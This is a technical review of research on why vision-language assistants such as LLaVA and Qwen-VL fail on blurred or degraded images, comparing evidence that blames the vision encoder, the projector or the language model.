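If the evidence is present and unused, directing the language model towards it should correct some errors. *Encoded but Unused* tested this by increasing attention from every word of the question to the visual tokens inside the object's box. Attention is how a language model weighs earlier tokens when it updates a later one. The intervention multiplied the weight of the tokens in the box by about 7.4, relative to all other tokens. The paper applied it at every layer because evidence became readable at different depths. In Qwen, for instance, evidence about material was strong in the early layers, while evidence about colour rose sharply near the end.

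The intervention corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12% of those in which it had found none. It also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong. The gap between the two correction rates is good evidence that VELens measures something real, because its results predicted which errors more attention could correct. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so either weak attention to the object isn't the whole problem or this way of strengthening it is too crude. Some of the 12% may have been lucky guesses, and in others VELens may have missed evidence.

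The method needs someone to mark the object first, so it tests the diagnosis but is not a practical remedy. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, avoid that requirement by using the model's own deep layers to find the regions containing the evidence. They highlight those regions with an attention-based mask while the model answers. This improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training, so the existing weights already supported better answers.

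### Blurring the part that matters

Blur plays a larger role in the work of Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*. For a question such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", software located the region the question was about, and Zhang blurred that region heavily. He then measured how far the model's prediction of the next word piece moved:

VSI = Σ p(w) ln( p(w) / p′(w) )

Here p(w) is the probability of word piece w with the original picture, and p′(w) is its probability with the blurred one. A Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) of 0 means the blur changed nothing. Zhang counted answers with a VSI below 0.05 as insensitive, and these made up 40% to 97% of answers across six models and three benchmarks.

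The threshold can class an answer as insensitive even when blurring the picture noticeably changes the model's probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% with the original picture and 79% with the blurred one, and "no" the remainder, the VSI is 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.79) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.21) ≈ 0.04. That answer would count as insensitive although the probability of "no" has about doubled.

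Zhang tested whether the encoders' features reflected the blur, using 83 pictures where Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to it. For each of the six models, he trained a linear probe on its encoder's features to tell the blurred pictures from the originals. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but blurring changed the models' top-ranked word on only 2% to 11% of the same pictures.

Several controls support the measurement. Zhang kept both versions of a picture on the same side of the split between training and test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising pictures. A probe on a separate CLIP encoder, which none of the six models uses, reached 82%. On pictures where the output responded strongly to blur, the probes on the models' own encoders reached 86% to 91%, so they had not hit a ceiling at 79%. Changing the strength of the blur left the ranking of sensitive and insensitive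 pictures largely the same. Blurring the whole picture almost always moved the output in a test of Qwen3-VL, where only 6% of answers stayed below the threshold.

These controls show that the encoders' features contain information about the blur, but not that they contain the answer. A probe can learn from the features that a region looks smooth even if they contain no information about a spoon. If the blur has erased the spoon, the features may indicate only that the picture is blurry.

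Zhang reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between the encoder and the language model, calculated by subtracting the rate of changed answers from probe accuracy. Much of that gap would appear even if the probes guessed at random. They would be right half the time, and answers changed on only 2% to 11% of the pictures, so the gap would still be about 0.4 to 0.5. The probes' accuracy is better judged by their margin over guessing, which is 22 to 29 points. The rate of changed answers is also low partly because Zhang chose the 83 pictures for having barely affected one of the six models.

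An unchanged answer can also be correct. If a picture contains no spoon, blurring any part of it should not change the answer "no". On the object-presence benchmark, 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of Qwen3-VL's answers were wrong, compared with none of the most sensitive fifth, so insensitivity was associated with errors there even though most insensitive answers were right. On a benchmark of visual details the relationship reversed, with errors in 15% of the least sensitive answers and 25% of the most sensitive. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also had a failure unrelated to vision, repeating a meaningless token endlessly on 67% of the object-presence questions. Zhang excluded these answers from the accuracy figures but included them in the sensitivity figures.

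The experiment shows that information in the encoder often has no effect on the output, but it can't show how often using that information would have corrected an answer. The probes were also more accurate where the models reacted more, so weaker traces of the blur in the features may explain part of the insensitivity.

### A claim from adversarial pictures

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Corrupted but Correct*, concluding that the language model determines whether a disturbance in the image affects the answer. They studied adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes computed to push a model towards a false description, unlike natural blur and noise, which are not designed to mislead.

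The team altered 200 photographs and gave them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose answers changed for some (the susceptible group) but not for others (the resistant group). They used the logit lens to track the rank of a word from the false description through the model. At the projector's output, the alteration had raised the word's rank in both groups. By the last layer, the word still ranked 3,754 places higher in the susceptible group than it did with the clean photographs, but in the resistant group it ranked 1,580 places lower. The team concludes that the alteration disturbs the encoder about equally in both groups, and that the language model then amplifies the false signal in the susceptible group and suppresses it in the resistant group.

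The paper's numbers fit this account poorly. At the projector's output, the word had moved up by 5,724 places in the susceptible group and 3,619 in the resistant one. The paper calls these shifts comparable, but the first is 58% larger, so the groups already differed before the language model processed anything. The language model did not amplify the signal in the susceptible group, where the shift shrank to 3,754 places. The shift shrank much more in the resistant group, which gives some support to the idea that the language model matters, but not to the idea that it alone determines the outcome.

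A linear probe on the projector's output could also predict which group an altered photograph belonged to, with an AUC of 0.858. This too suggests that much of the outcome was settled before the language model. The team admits that the test is partly circular, because they defined the groups by a score computed from the same features, and that their evidence is correlational. Swapping internal vectors between runs would have tested whether the suppression caused the resistance, but their software could not do this for the model they studied.

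Another result raises doubts about the measurements. The team recorded the rank of a second word from the false description, given that the model had already written the word before it. The rank was exactly 3,488 out of 152,064 for all 200 photographs, altered or not. They interpret this as a fixed property of the model. More likely, the measurement did not depend on the picture at all, perhaps because the picture never entered the calculation. If the picture had any influence, 200 different photographs would be unlikely to produce the same rank.

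Even a sound version of the result would transfer poorly to blurry photographs. A language model answers better when it gives little weight to the signal added to an adversarial picture, because that signal is false. The signal left in a blurred picture of a whippet is faint but mostly true, so discounting it would make the model's answers worse.

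## The view that the fault lies in the projector between them

The projector is by far the smallest part of the model, next to the vision encoder and the language model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, count 21 million parameters in the projector of LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter version. All the visual evidence has to pass through it to reach the language model. Some researchers therefore suspect that the encoder's features and the language model are both adequate, and that many errors arise in the conversion between them.

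Projector designs differ in how much they must discard. LLaVA's projector turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 4,096, so it has room to keep everything. The projector of Idefics2, another open assistant, reduces 576 vectors to 64 and outputs about 40% as many numbers as it receives. Qwen2.5-VL's projector merges every four patches into one and outputs about 70% as many.

### Features outside the range the projector learned

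The argument about degraded images starts from the fact that the projector is trained mostly on clean pictures. Training does not determine how the projector responds to changes in features that hardly vary among those pictures.

In an invented example, an encoder describes each dog with two numbers, a and b. On sharp photographs, a is 1 for whippets and −1 for greyhounds, and b is always 0. The projector computes h = 2a + 3b, and the language model has learned to write "whippet" when h is positive. Training determined the 2, but the 3 is left over from the random starting values because b was always 0 in training. Blur changes a whippet's features to a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The encoder still separates the breeds, since a blurred greyhound has a = −0.5. But h is now −0.5 for the whippet, so the assistant writes "greyhound".

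The visual tokens still encode the breed, with h at −0.5 for blurred whippets and −2.5 for blurred greyhounds, so a probe trained on blurred pictures would tell them apart. The error therefore counts as a utilization failure, although the projector caused it and the language model behaved as trained.

How often this happens depends on how unfamiliar degraded features are. Chandhok and colleagues presume that many common degradations appear often in large training sets. If so, b would not always have been 0.

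If degradation pushed all features out of range in the same direction, shifting them back should repair the answers. In the example, adding 0.5 to every b would do it. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, with three small open assistants and 15 kinds of degradation at severity 5. At chosen layers of the encoder, they replaced each number x in a vector with

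T(x) = m + (s / s′)(x − m′)

where m and s are the average and standard deviation of that number on clean pictures, and m′ and s′ are the same quantities on degraded ones. Degradation had cost the assistants 8.1, 12.3 and 10.4 points on a test of questions about real scenes. A version that weighted the correction by how far the averages had drifted won back only 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 of those points.

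The exception was reduced contrast, where the correction recovered more than half of the loss in two of the three assistants. This fits the out-of-range argument, since lower contrast changes the whole picture uniformly. The correction did not help with JPEG compression or pixelation. The team found that most of the shift differs from token to token within a picture, so there is little shared shift to correct.

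They also trained a small network to map each degraded vector to its clean counterpart, using matched pairs that no deployed assistant would have. It recovered at most a quarter of the loss. The network processed one vector at a time, as LLaVA's projector does, so training such a projector on degraded images might not help much either. The comparison is loose because the network was trained to reproduce clean features inside the encoder, while a projector could be trained directly on right and wrong answers.

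Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, built an assistant that should be vulnerable to degraded images if the fault lies in the projector. They trained only a projector of about 50 million parameters, which connects the frozen vision encoder of Kimi K2.6 to a frozen text-only language model, GLM-5.3. On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions with pictures, moderate changes in noise, brightness and saturation did not clearly lower the overall score, but extreme noise lowered it by 21.4 points.

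The assistant scored 62.9% with the original pictures and 41.9% without any, so extreme noise removed roughly everything the pictures had contributed. This is weak evidence about the projector, since noise that strong may leave nothing for it to convert. The results under mild conditions are more informative, and they are evidence against the idea that a projector fails as soon as pictures differ from its training data. The evidence is modest because the assistant scored so well without pictures that it had only 21 points to lose.

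### The component analysis in V2R-Bench

Fan and colleagues make the most explicit case against the projector. They tested 21 models on V2R-Bench, their benchmark of 428,000 images, using simple tasks, mainly naming an object and saying which of eight directions an arrow points in. The images vary the object's position, scale, orientation and surroundings. Accuracy was poor throughout. With objects in varying positions, GPT-4o named 31.5% correctly, the best result, and LLaVA-1.5 named 5.6%. A model can get a high robustness score on the benchmark by giving consistently wrong answers. One version of LLaVA-1.6 scored 96.8 for robustness while naming 1.7% of the objects correctly.

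The team then examined each part in turn. When an object's size or background changed, the encoder's label probabilities shifted along with the assistant's next word, and probes on the encoder showed position biases similar to the assistant's. Some of the weakness therefore exists before the projector.

To examine the projector, researchers trained linear probes on the features before and after projection. Random guessing would be about 1% accurate on objects, which had 90 classes, and 12.5% accurate on directions.

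| Probe accuracy | Objects, before | Objects, after | Directions, before | Directions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.2% | 3.2% | 82.6% | 11.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.6% | 14.1% | 91.2% | 20.7% |
| VILA | 21.9% | 9.7% | 96.5% | 13.2% |
| InternVL | 22.1% | 13.2% | 96.4% | 33.9% |
| Ovis | 21.9% | 13.3% | 96.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.2% | 11.9% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.6% | 65.9% | 100% | 100% |

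The team takes these drops as a sign of "irrecoverable semantic information loss". The paper's other results don't support the word "irrecoverable". In the main results, LLaVA-1.5 named the arrow's direction correctly 40% to 51% of the time, while the probe on its visual tokens did no better than guessing. The language model had no other source for the direction, so the tokens must have carried it in a form that the probe missed. (A separate table on position gives LLaVA-1.5 only 15% to 18%, which would make the gap much smaller.)

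Results from Qwen2-VL are a second reason to doubt this view. The model's probe accuracy on objects rose by 21 points after projection, although a projector can't add information about the picture. The probes must be measuring how easily a simple classifier can extract a fact, which can change while the information stays the same. When Chandhok and colleagues probed for dog breeds, accuracy fell only about three points at LLaVA-1.5's projector, so the size of the drop also depends heavily on the task and the probe's setup.

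Using the method described earlier, Fan and colleagues found that the words they decoded from the visual tokens changed a good deal when the object moved or shrank. In a plot, the tokens lay close to the encoder's features and far from the vectors for words. The team concludes that the tokens act like soft prompts, which are learned vectors that steer a language model without corresponding to any word, and that such prompts are unstable.

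Lee and colleagues give reasons not to infer misalignment from this distance. In their version with GLM-5.2, the average visual token and the average text token were almost perpendicular at the input (cosine similarity 0.02), yet the assistant still scored 14.5 points higher on MMMU-Pro with the images than without them. On a photograph of a dog on grass, the logit lens decoded the dog's patches as "grass" in the early layers. The team then used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how the remaining layers would change a vector before it becomes a word, and this decoded the same patches as "dog" from layer 12 of 78. Decoding words directly from visual tokens can therefore give a misleading picture of how the language model will interpret them.

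The last test bypassed the visual parts by using the text grids described earlier. Replacing the asterisks around the animal's name with random words distracted some of the language models. Qwen-2.5 fell only from 99.4% to 97.2%, but Deepseek-7B fell from 85.4% to 41.7%. The team infers from the good results that the vulnerability comes mainly from the encoder and the projector. But the test cannot distinguish between the two, and it is much easier than recognising a picture because the word "dog" is already in the input.

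The paper concludes that inadequate alignment between vision and language is the "primary bottleneck", and an appendix names the projector as the main cause. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that LLaVA-type projectors rearrange features in ways that make some facts harder to read. The team also blames the architecture rather than the data because training on more varied pictures helped little, but it concedes that it probably used too few of them.

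The conclusion applies only in part to degraded images. Moving or rotating an object leaves its pixels sharp, whereas blur and noise alter the fine texture of every patch. Shrinking an object comes closest to degrading the image, because a small object covers few pixels. LLaVA's accuracy fell as objects shrank until they filled about a hundredth of the picture. The paper includes one test with blur, in which the team replaced letters in fluent text with wrong ones and blurred them. The team ran that test on complete assistants, so the results can't show what the projector did to the blurred letters.

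### Measuring what the projector loses

Li and colleagues set out to measure the loss itself, partly by comparing each picture's nearest neighbours. For each picture, they find the most similar pictures using the encoder's features, do the same using the visual tokens, and compute the share that appears in both lists. If two of a picture's three nearest neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 0.67.

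They also trained a separate network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the visual tokens. The loss for each patch is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction, so a map of the loss shows which parts of a picture are hardest to recover.

| | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours kept (bird photographs) | 40% | 39% | 8% |
| Same species among the five nearest, before projection | 21.8% | 30.8% | 11.7% |
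| Same species among the five nearest, after projection | 17.2% | 25.3% | 26.4% |
| Reconstruction loss (everyday photographs) | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.07 |

In LLaVA and Idefics2, projection made it harder to find another bird of the same species, which looks like damage to fine detail. Qwen2.5-VL's projector changed the neighbours most, yet it more than doubled the success rate. The team suspects that this comes from continuing to train the encoder together with the other parts of the model. A change in neighbours evidently does not always mean that information was lost.

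The reconstruction losses are even harder to compare across models. The team had scaled the vectors using their average and standard deviation, so a network that ignored its input and always returned the average would score about 1 if the loss is averaged over a vector's entries. Qwen2.5-VL's loss of 1.07 is no better than that, although the assistant clearly gets a good deal of information from images, so its reconstruction network probably failed to learn. When the team switched LLaVA's reconstruction network to the type used for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, the loss rose from about 0.05 to 0.23 with no change to the projector. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the projector or the reconstruction network is responsible for the loss.

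Comparisons within a single model avoid this problem. LLaVA's captions scored 74 on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, for the quarter of pictures with the highest loss, and 87 for the quarter with the lowest. Another test used photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, with questions whose answers lie in a marked region. LLaVA was wrong more often when the loss in that region was high. When asked "What is the fifth number?" about one photograph, it answered "18" instead of "8", and patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest loss.

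These correlations are weak (about −0.08 to −0.10 for LLaVA's captions), and they may arise because small digits are hard for every part of the assistant, including the projector. Many photographs by blind people are presumably blurry or badly framed, but the team did not compare good and bad ones, so the study doesn't show whether the loss at the projector grows as image quality falls.

Losing information in the projector can be useful. *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) measured the von Neumann entropy of the vectors, which is high when they spread evenly over many directions and low when they concentrate in a few. Entropy fell after projection, and fell more with a two-layer projector than with a single matrix. The paper attributes the fall to the removal of redundant information.

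### Assistants with discrete visual tokens

Some assistants replace each visual vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. This step, vector quantization, can absorb a small degradation or amplify it. Suppose the codebook has the entries 0 and 1. If blur moves a value from 0.4 to 0.3, the code stays at 0 and the language model receives the same code as it would from the sharp picture, but if blur moves the value to 0.55, the code changes to 1.

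In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) blurred pictures before encoding them and measured how much the vectors in the language model's early layers differed from those for the sharp pictures. The difference peaked early in Chameleon but not in VILA-U, and the team attributes this contrast to the networks that turn pictures into codes. Chameleon's codes enter the language model's vocabulary directly, as words do, so a separate projector can't be at fault there. The team tested one model of each type and measured internal activity rather than the accuracy of answers.

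The same team also changed the projector while keeping everything else fixed. Starting from LLaVA-1.6's encoder and language model, they trained two projectors on the same 50,000 captions, one with a codebook of 16,384 entries and the other an ordinary two-layer projector. On questions about whether an object is present, where half the right answers are "yes", the assistant with the codebook answered "yes" 85.5% of the time and the other 13.7%. The choice of projector changed the bias. It is less clear that quantization ruined a working assistant, because neither projector had trained for long and both versions were right only about half the time, against 86% for the original LLaVA-1.6.

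The codebook version did lose a great deal of information. It used only 82 of its 16,384 entries, so each visual token could carry at most log₂ 82 ≈ 6.4 bits. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) identifies this kind of limit on bits per token as a key factor in how much meaning discrete tokens can hold, and finds that reconstruction error does not reliably predict how well a model understands pictures. This is another reason to be cautious about the reconstruction losses that Li and colleagues report for ordinary projectors.

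### The case that projectors keep nearly everything

Other probes recover most of the information they target after projection. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 questions paired with irrelevant pictures. A probe on the averaged visual tokens identified which of 20 categories the picture came from with 74% to 79% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Lee and colleagues could separate an object's patches from the background with an AUC of 0.96 at the projector's output, and all 78 layers of the language model together raised that by at most 0.03.

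Results like these rule out a projector that garbles everything, but not one that loses fine detail. Telling 20 categories apart takes about 4.3 bits, and an averaged vector can carry that much even if the projector has blurred every letter and small object in the picture. The losses that Li and colleagues found were in such details.

The best evidence that a projector can limit an assistant comes from training the projector alone. Lee and colleagues froze the encoder and GLM-5.2 and trained the projector on 1,000 examples of a single visual skill. On a separate benchmark, accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% at matching a point across two pictures, and from 53.8% to 76.9% at matching art styles. Counting improved by only 5.8 points. The frozen encoder must already have supplied the visual information behind these gains, and the frozen language model must have been able to use it once it arrived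 in a suitable form. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, got the largest gains on most of their tasks by training the language model, so adjusting either the projector or the language model can sometimes make up for a poor fit between them.

All of those pictures were clean. Work by Piórczyński and colleagues suggests a different difficulty with degraded ones. Repairing a damaged token requires information from the rest of the picture, which a projector that converts each vector separately cannot access.

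## The view that a strong language model makes up for weak visual features

Unlike LLaVA's projector, the language model can combine information from different patches, because at every layer a visual token's vector can take in information from the visual tokens before it. If the patches on a whippet's ear are too blurry to identify alone, the model may be able to identify them using the patches on its muzzle and neck. Some researchers therefore expect a strong language model to compensate for part of what a weak encoder misses.

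A language model can compensate for weak visual features only by moving evidence from one token to another or by filling the gap from its language prior. By the data processing inequality, it can't restore evidence that all the visual tokens lack.

### Reading more from the same encoder

CLIP's image encoder records how objects are arranged, even though CLIP is poor at telling whether a mug stands to the left or the right of a plate. Li, Koh and Du (2024) showed this in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* by comparing CLIP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which contains the same encoder with the same weights. Both had to choose between captions that differed only in "left" and "right". CLIP chose correctly for 49.0% of the photographs, no better than guessing, and LLaVA for 96.6%. CLIP failed because its way of comparing pictures with captions missed the arrangement recorded in the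 encoder's features.

The three researchers then looked for what CLIP lacked. Training CLIP further on LLaVA's data didn't help (50.5%). A stronger text network built from the language model Llama 3 didn't help either (also 50.5%), even in a version of CLIP that used separate patch vectors and their positions. But when they retrained LLaVA with only CLIP's single vector for the whole picture, its accuracy was 44.2%, against 84.5% for a LLaVA retrained in the same way with all the patches. The question also mattered, because when they converted LLaVA into a CLIP-like system that turns a picture and a question into one vector, it scored 97.1% with the question and 49.5% without it.

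This suggests that the probes of Chandhok and colleagues, which reached only about 50% on spatial relations, may have understated what CLIP's features contain. Averaging a picture's patch vectors discards much of the information about where things are.

Li, Koh and Du showed that a multimodal assistant can extract more information from CLIP's vision encoder than CLIP itself does. They did not test whether the assistant's language model can make up for visual features that are worse than usual.

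### Recognising a part from its own patches

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether the language model can repair weak visual features. The task used parts of animals and people, because an image patch showing one part is hard to interpret without its surroundings. For example, a patch of brown fur could belong to a dog's tail or its leg, and the rest of the dog shows which.

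Their pictures come from Pascal Panoptic Parts, a dataset in which annotators outlined the parts of each object. The team kept seven classes (birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses, sheep and people) and only pictures with a single member of the class, covering at least a fifth of the image. They also masked the animal or person, had the assistant caption the rest, and dropped the picture if the caption still mentioned the hidden object, because the assistant had inferred it from the surroundings. This left 567 pictures with 2,840 part regions, such as a cat's tail.

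To score a region, the team proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the assistant the picture without a question.
2. At each layer of the language model, they applied the logit lens to every patch in the region.
3. They added up the probabilities of variants such as "leg" and "legs", and noted the position k of the right word in the resulting ranking.
4. They converted k into a score r between 0 and 1.
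5. They took the best score among the region's patches, because a few patches usually hold most of the information about an object.

The conversion in step 4 is

r = 1 − log(k) / log(|V|)

where |V| is the number of word pieces in the vocabulary. With 32,000 word pieces, first place scores 1, tenth place 0.78 and thousandth place 0.33. The logarithm makes the step from tenth to first place count as much as the step from ten-thousandth to thousandth.

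The four assistants all use the same version of CLIP, which has 24 layers. These are their scores with nothing blocked, averaged over the seven classes:

| Assistant | Language model | Part score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | 0.89 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Vicuna, 7 billion | 0.90 |
| BakLLaVA | Mistral, 7 billion | 0.86 |
| TinyLLaVA | TinyLLaMA, 1.1 billion | 0.78 |

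A score of 0.89 corresponds to about third place in the vocabulary. The 13-billion-parameter language model had no advantage over the 7-billion-parameter one when the encoder worked normally.

### Cutting a region off from the rest of the picture

Attention blocking sets chosen attention weights to zero. Geva and colleagues used it in 2023 to study how text-only language models recall facts. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes doing this by adding minus infinity to the raw attention scores before the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights. The blocked weights become zero, and the patch's other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. Suppose a tail patch gives a weight of 0.5 to itself, 0.3 to another tail patch and 0.2 to the cat's back. Blocking attention to the back changes the first two weights to 0.625 and 0.375.

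Takishita and colleagues blocked attention between the part region and the rest of the picture. In the encoder, where every patch can attend to every other, they blocked both directions. In the language model, they stopped the region's tokens from attending to earlier patches outside the region. They did not block attention among patches inside the region or among those outside it.

| Attention blocked in | Part identification |
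|---|---|
| Neither | Baseline |
| Language model only | Slightly below the baseline, with almost no drop in BakLLaVA |
| Encoder and language model | Far below the baseline, with little recovery in later layers |
| Encoder only | Well above the result with both blocked, and fairly close to the baseline in LLaVA-1.5 13B |

The second row shows that the language model adds little to features that are already good. The team describes the language model as mainly a "reader" in this case. Two studies of undisturbed assistants are compatible with that. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the vectors of visual tokens changed very little in the language model. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) describes a smooth, steady change across the layers, which could be small.

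The last two rows provide the evidence that the language model can compensate for weak visual features. The encoder processed the region in isolation in both, and the rows differ only in whether the language model could connect the region to the rest of the picture. When it could, most of the lost identification came back. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because information about the cat's head and back was still in their own visual tokens, and the language model could use it to interpret the tail.

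Recovery was weaker in LLaVA-1.5 7B and BakLLaVA than in LLaVA-1.5 13B, and TinyLLaVA showed the same pattern with smaller effects. The two LLaVA models give the fairest comparison because their language models come from the same family, while BakLLaVA and TinyLLaVA differ from them in more than size. Language-model size has also mattered in other study designs that used clean images, as in LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet scores.

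Some parts hardly needed context at all. A person's leg remained easy to identify even with attention blocked in both networks.

### Which encoder layers the language model can replace

The team next blocked attention in the encoder's last 6, 12 or 18 layers, or in all 24, and left the language model intact. With six layers blocked, LLaVA-1.5 13B scored almost exactly as well as with none blocked, but BakLLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 7B still fell clearly short of their unblocked scores. With 12 layers blocked, the scores were closer to those with all 24 blocked, and with 18 they were almost the same.

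Takishita and colleagues conclude that a strong language model can do the work of the vision encoder's last layers, which build up the meaning of a scene, but can't replace the low-level visual features that the first six layers extract.

The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. If the language model could not replace the exchange between patches in the first six layers, leaving those layers intact should have helped, but it hardly did. Scores fell as the team blocked layers 7 to 18, so the exchange that the language model cannot replace seems to happen there, or to need the early and middle layers together. The blocking never affected how the encoder processed a region's own pixels, so edges and textures inside the region survived in every condition. A direct test would block only the first six layers.

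In the intact 13B model, part scores rise in two jumps, roughly 20% and 40% of the way through the language model. As the team blocked more encoder layers, the jumps kept their shape but came later. They explain the delay by saying that the language model has to add the missing context to the region's vectors before it can identify the part.

The order of the tokens limits this repair. LLaVA lists patches row by row from the top, so the tokens for a cat's ear come before those for its body and can't draw on them. The tokens for a paw at the bottom can draw on nearly the whole cat. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, mention the same restriction as a reason not to erase the most important patches completely when training a language model to repair visual tokens.

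### What a high part score can hide

The score depends only on where the right word ranks, not on the words for other parts. Suppose the language model only spreads the information "this is a cat" to every patch, and the words for the dataset's nine cat parts fill the top nine places everywhere. The average score would be about 0.86, close to the 0.89 that LLaVA-1.5 13B reached on cats, even though no patch's ranking would show whether it covered an ear or a tail. Taking the best patch in a region also raises the score. If words ranked at random, a single patch would score about 0.10 on average, but the best of 20 independent patches would score about 0.35.

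The real assistants do better than this worst case. The team labelled every patch with its top-ranked part and measured the overlap with human outlines. LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B reached 14.7% and 14.8%, while CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects, reached 22.3%. The patches of an intact assistant therefore distinguish parts to some degree. But the team reports this test only for intact assistants, so part of the recovery under blocking could come from prior knowledge of which parts a cat has.

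A repair inside the visual tokens may also come too late to affect the answer. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took questions that an assistant answered correctly on a clean picture but wrongly on a blurred, noisy or darkened copy. As the assistant processed the degraded copy, they replaced the visual-token vectors with those from the clean picture. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, this corrected nearly all the answers at the first layer of the language model, about half as many by layer 10 of 32, and none by layer 24. They also blocked the question's words from attending to the picture from a given layer onwards. When the block began at layer 10, about half of the answers that needed the picture survived.

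By then, much of the evidence has moved into the vectors for the question's words. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), copying those vectors from a normal run into a run on random noise was enough to reach at least 81.9% accuracy on every task.

The part scores of LLaVA-1.5 7B, however, kept rising until around layer 19, about 60% of the way through the language model, and blocking the encoder delays the rise in at least the 13B model. Some of the repair that the logit lens detects may therefore happen after the assistant has stopped using the visual tokens. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different pictures. A vector may also be useful to the question's words before the logit lens can decode it. Still, the possibility of late repair is a reason to check answers as well as part scores.

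### From blocked attention to blurred photographs

The language model's compensation for weak visual features probably carries over only partly to degraded images, and less to blurred images than to noisy ones. This is an inference from the results of Takishita and colleagues, who did not degrade any images.

In their experiment, only the part region lost its context. The patches outside it still exchanged information normally and came from sharp pixels, so the language model had good evidence to draw on. In a blurred photograph, every patch has lost detail, including those that would have to supply the missing context, and the detail is missing from the pixels as well as the features. If the team is right that language models can't redo low-level visual work, they are even less likely to compensate for noise and blur, which damage the signal that this work relies on.

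Combining patches can help more with noise than with heavy blur. Suppose each patch of a noisy dog photograph gives one number that averages 1 for a whippet and −1 for a greyhound, with random errors of standard deviation 4. One patch identifies the breed 60% of the time. Averaging 16 patches with independent errors cuts the standard deviation to 1 and raises accuracy to 84%, and averaging 64 raises it to 98%. If heavy blur makes the two breeds' patches identical, averaging them doesn't help. The encoder also combines patches, so the language model can help only where the encoder has left evidence scattered across them.

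*Position* maps where Qwen2.5-VL attends and finds that the language model mostly missed the important regions on all but one task, in both the 7-billion and the 72-billion-parameter versions. This is a reason not to expect size alone to make up for weak visual features, although attention maps are only indirect evidence of what a model uses.

Changing how the assistant is trained may help even where a larger language model doesn't. During training, Parikh and colleagues masked some visual tokens, added noise to others, and taught the language model to reconstruct the clean encoder features from its own middle layers. They report higher accuracy and smaller drops on moderately and severely degraded pictures than for the same assistants trained in the ordinary way. Because the encoder stayed fixed, the gain must come from the parts after it. Accuracy on clean pictures also rose, so some of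 the benefit may come from better use of features in general.

A more direct check would repeat the part-identification test on degraded copies of the same 567 pictures, at each severity, with attention in the language model either intact or blocked around the region. On sharp pictures, blocking it costs little. If the language model compensates for degradation, the cost should grow with severity, and grow more for the 13B model than for the 7B one. Three additions would make the result easier to interpret:

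- Blurring only the part region in some copies and the whole picture in others would show whether the repair depends on sharp surroundings.
- Replacing the region with plain grey would measure how much of the score comes from expectation, since grey patches contain no evidence of a tail.
- Asking the assistant to name the marked part, and ranking the right part against the animal's other parts, would show whether the repair reaches the answer.

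## At which stage the loss appears when an image is degraded

The four views predict different patterns in what researchers can read from an assistant at successive stages, on sharp pictures and on degraded copies. If the encoder loses the detail, degrading the image should lower scores by about the same amount at the encoder and at every later stage. If the projector or the language model is at fault, the drop should grow after the encoder. If a strong language model compensates, the drop should be smaller in the answers than at the encoder.

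Chandhok and colleagues measured this in *Response Wide Shut?* by comparing their encoder, projector and output probes with the answers the assistants wrote.

### The probes on sharp pictures

Each task was a choice from a short list. The assistants had to pick the main object from 15 everyday kinds, the breed of a dog from 15 breeds, the species of a bird from 15 species, the number of objects from one to four, or the position of one object relative to another. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 with its 7-billion-parameter language model:

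| Task | Guessing | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Output probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 7% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 7% | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting | 25% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Spatial relations | 25% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

On breeds and species, the encoder probe was 65 points more accurate than the model's written answers. The output probe did about as badly as the answers, so the problem was not just that the model worded a correct conclusion badly. InstructBLIP, an assistant built on BLIP-2, did have that problem on one set of everyday objects, where its output probe was right 95.0% of the time and its written answers 70.0%.

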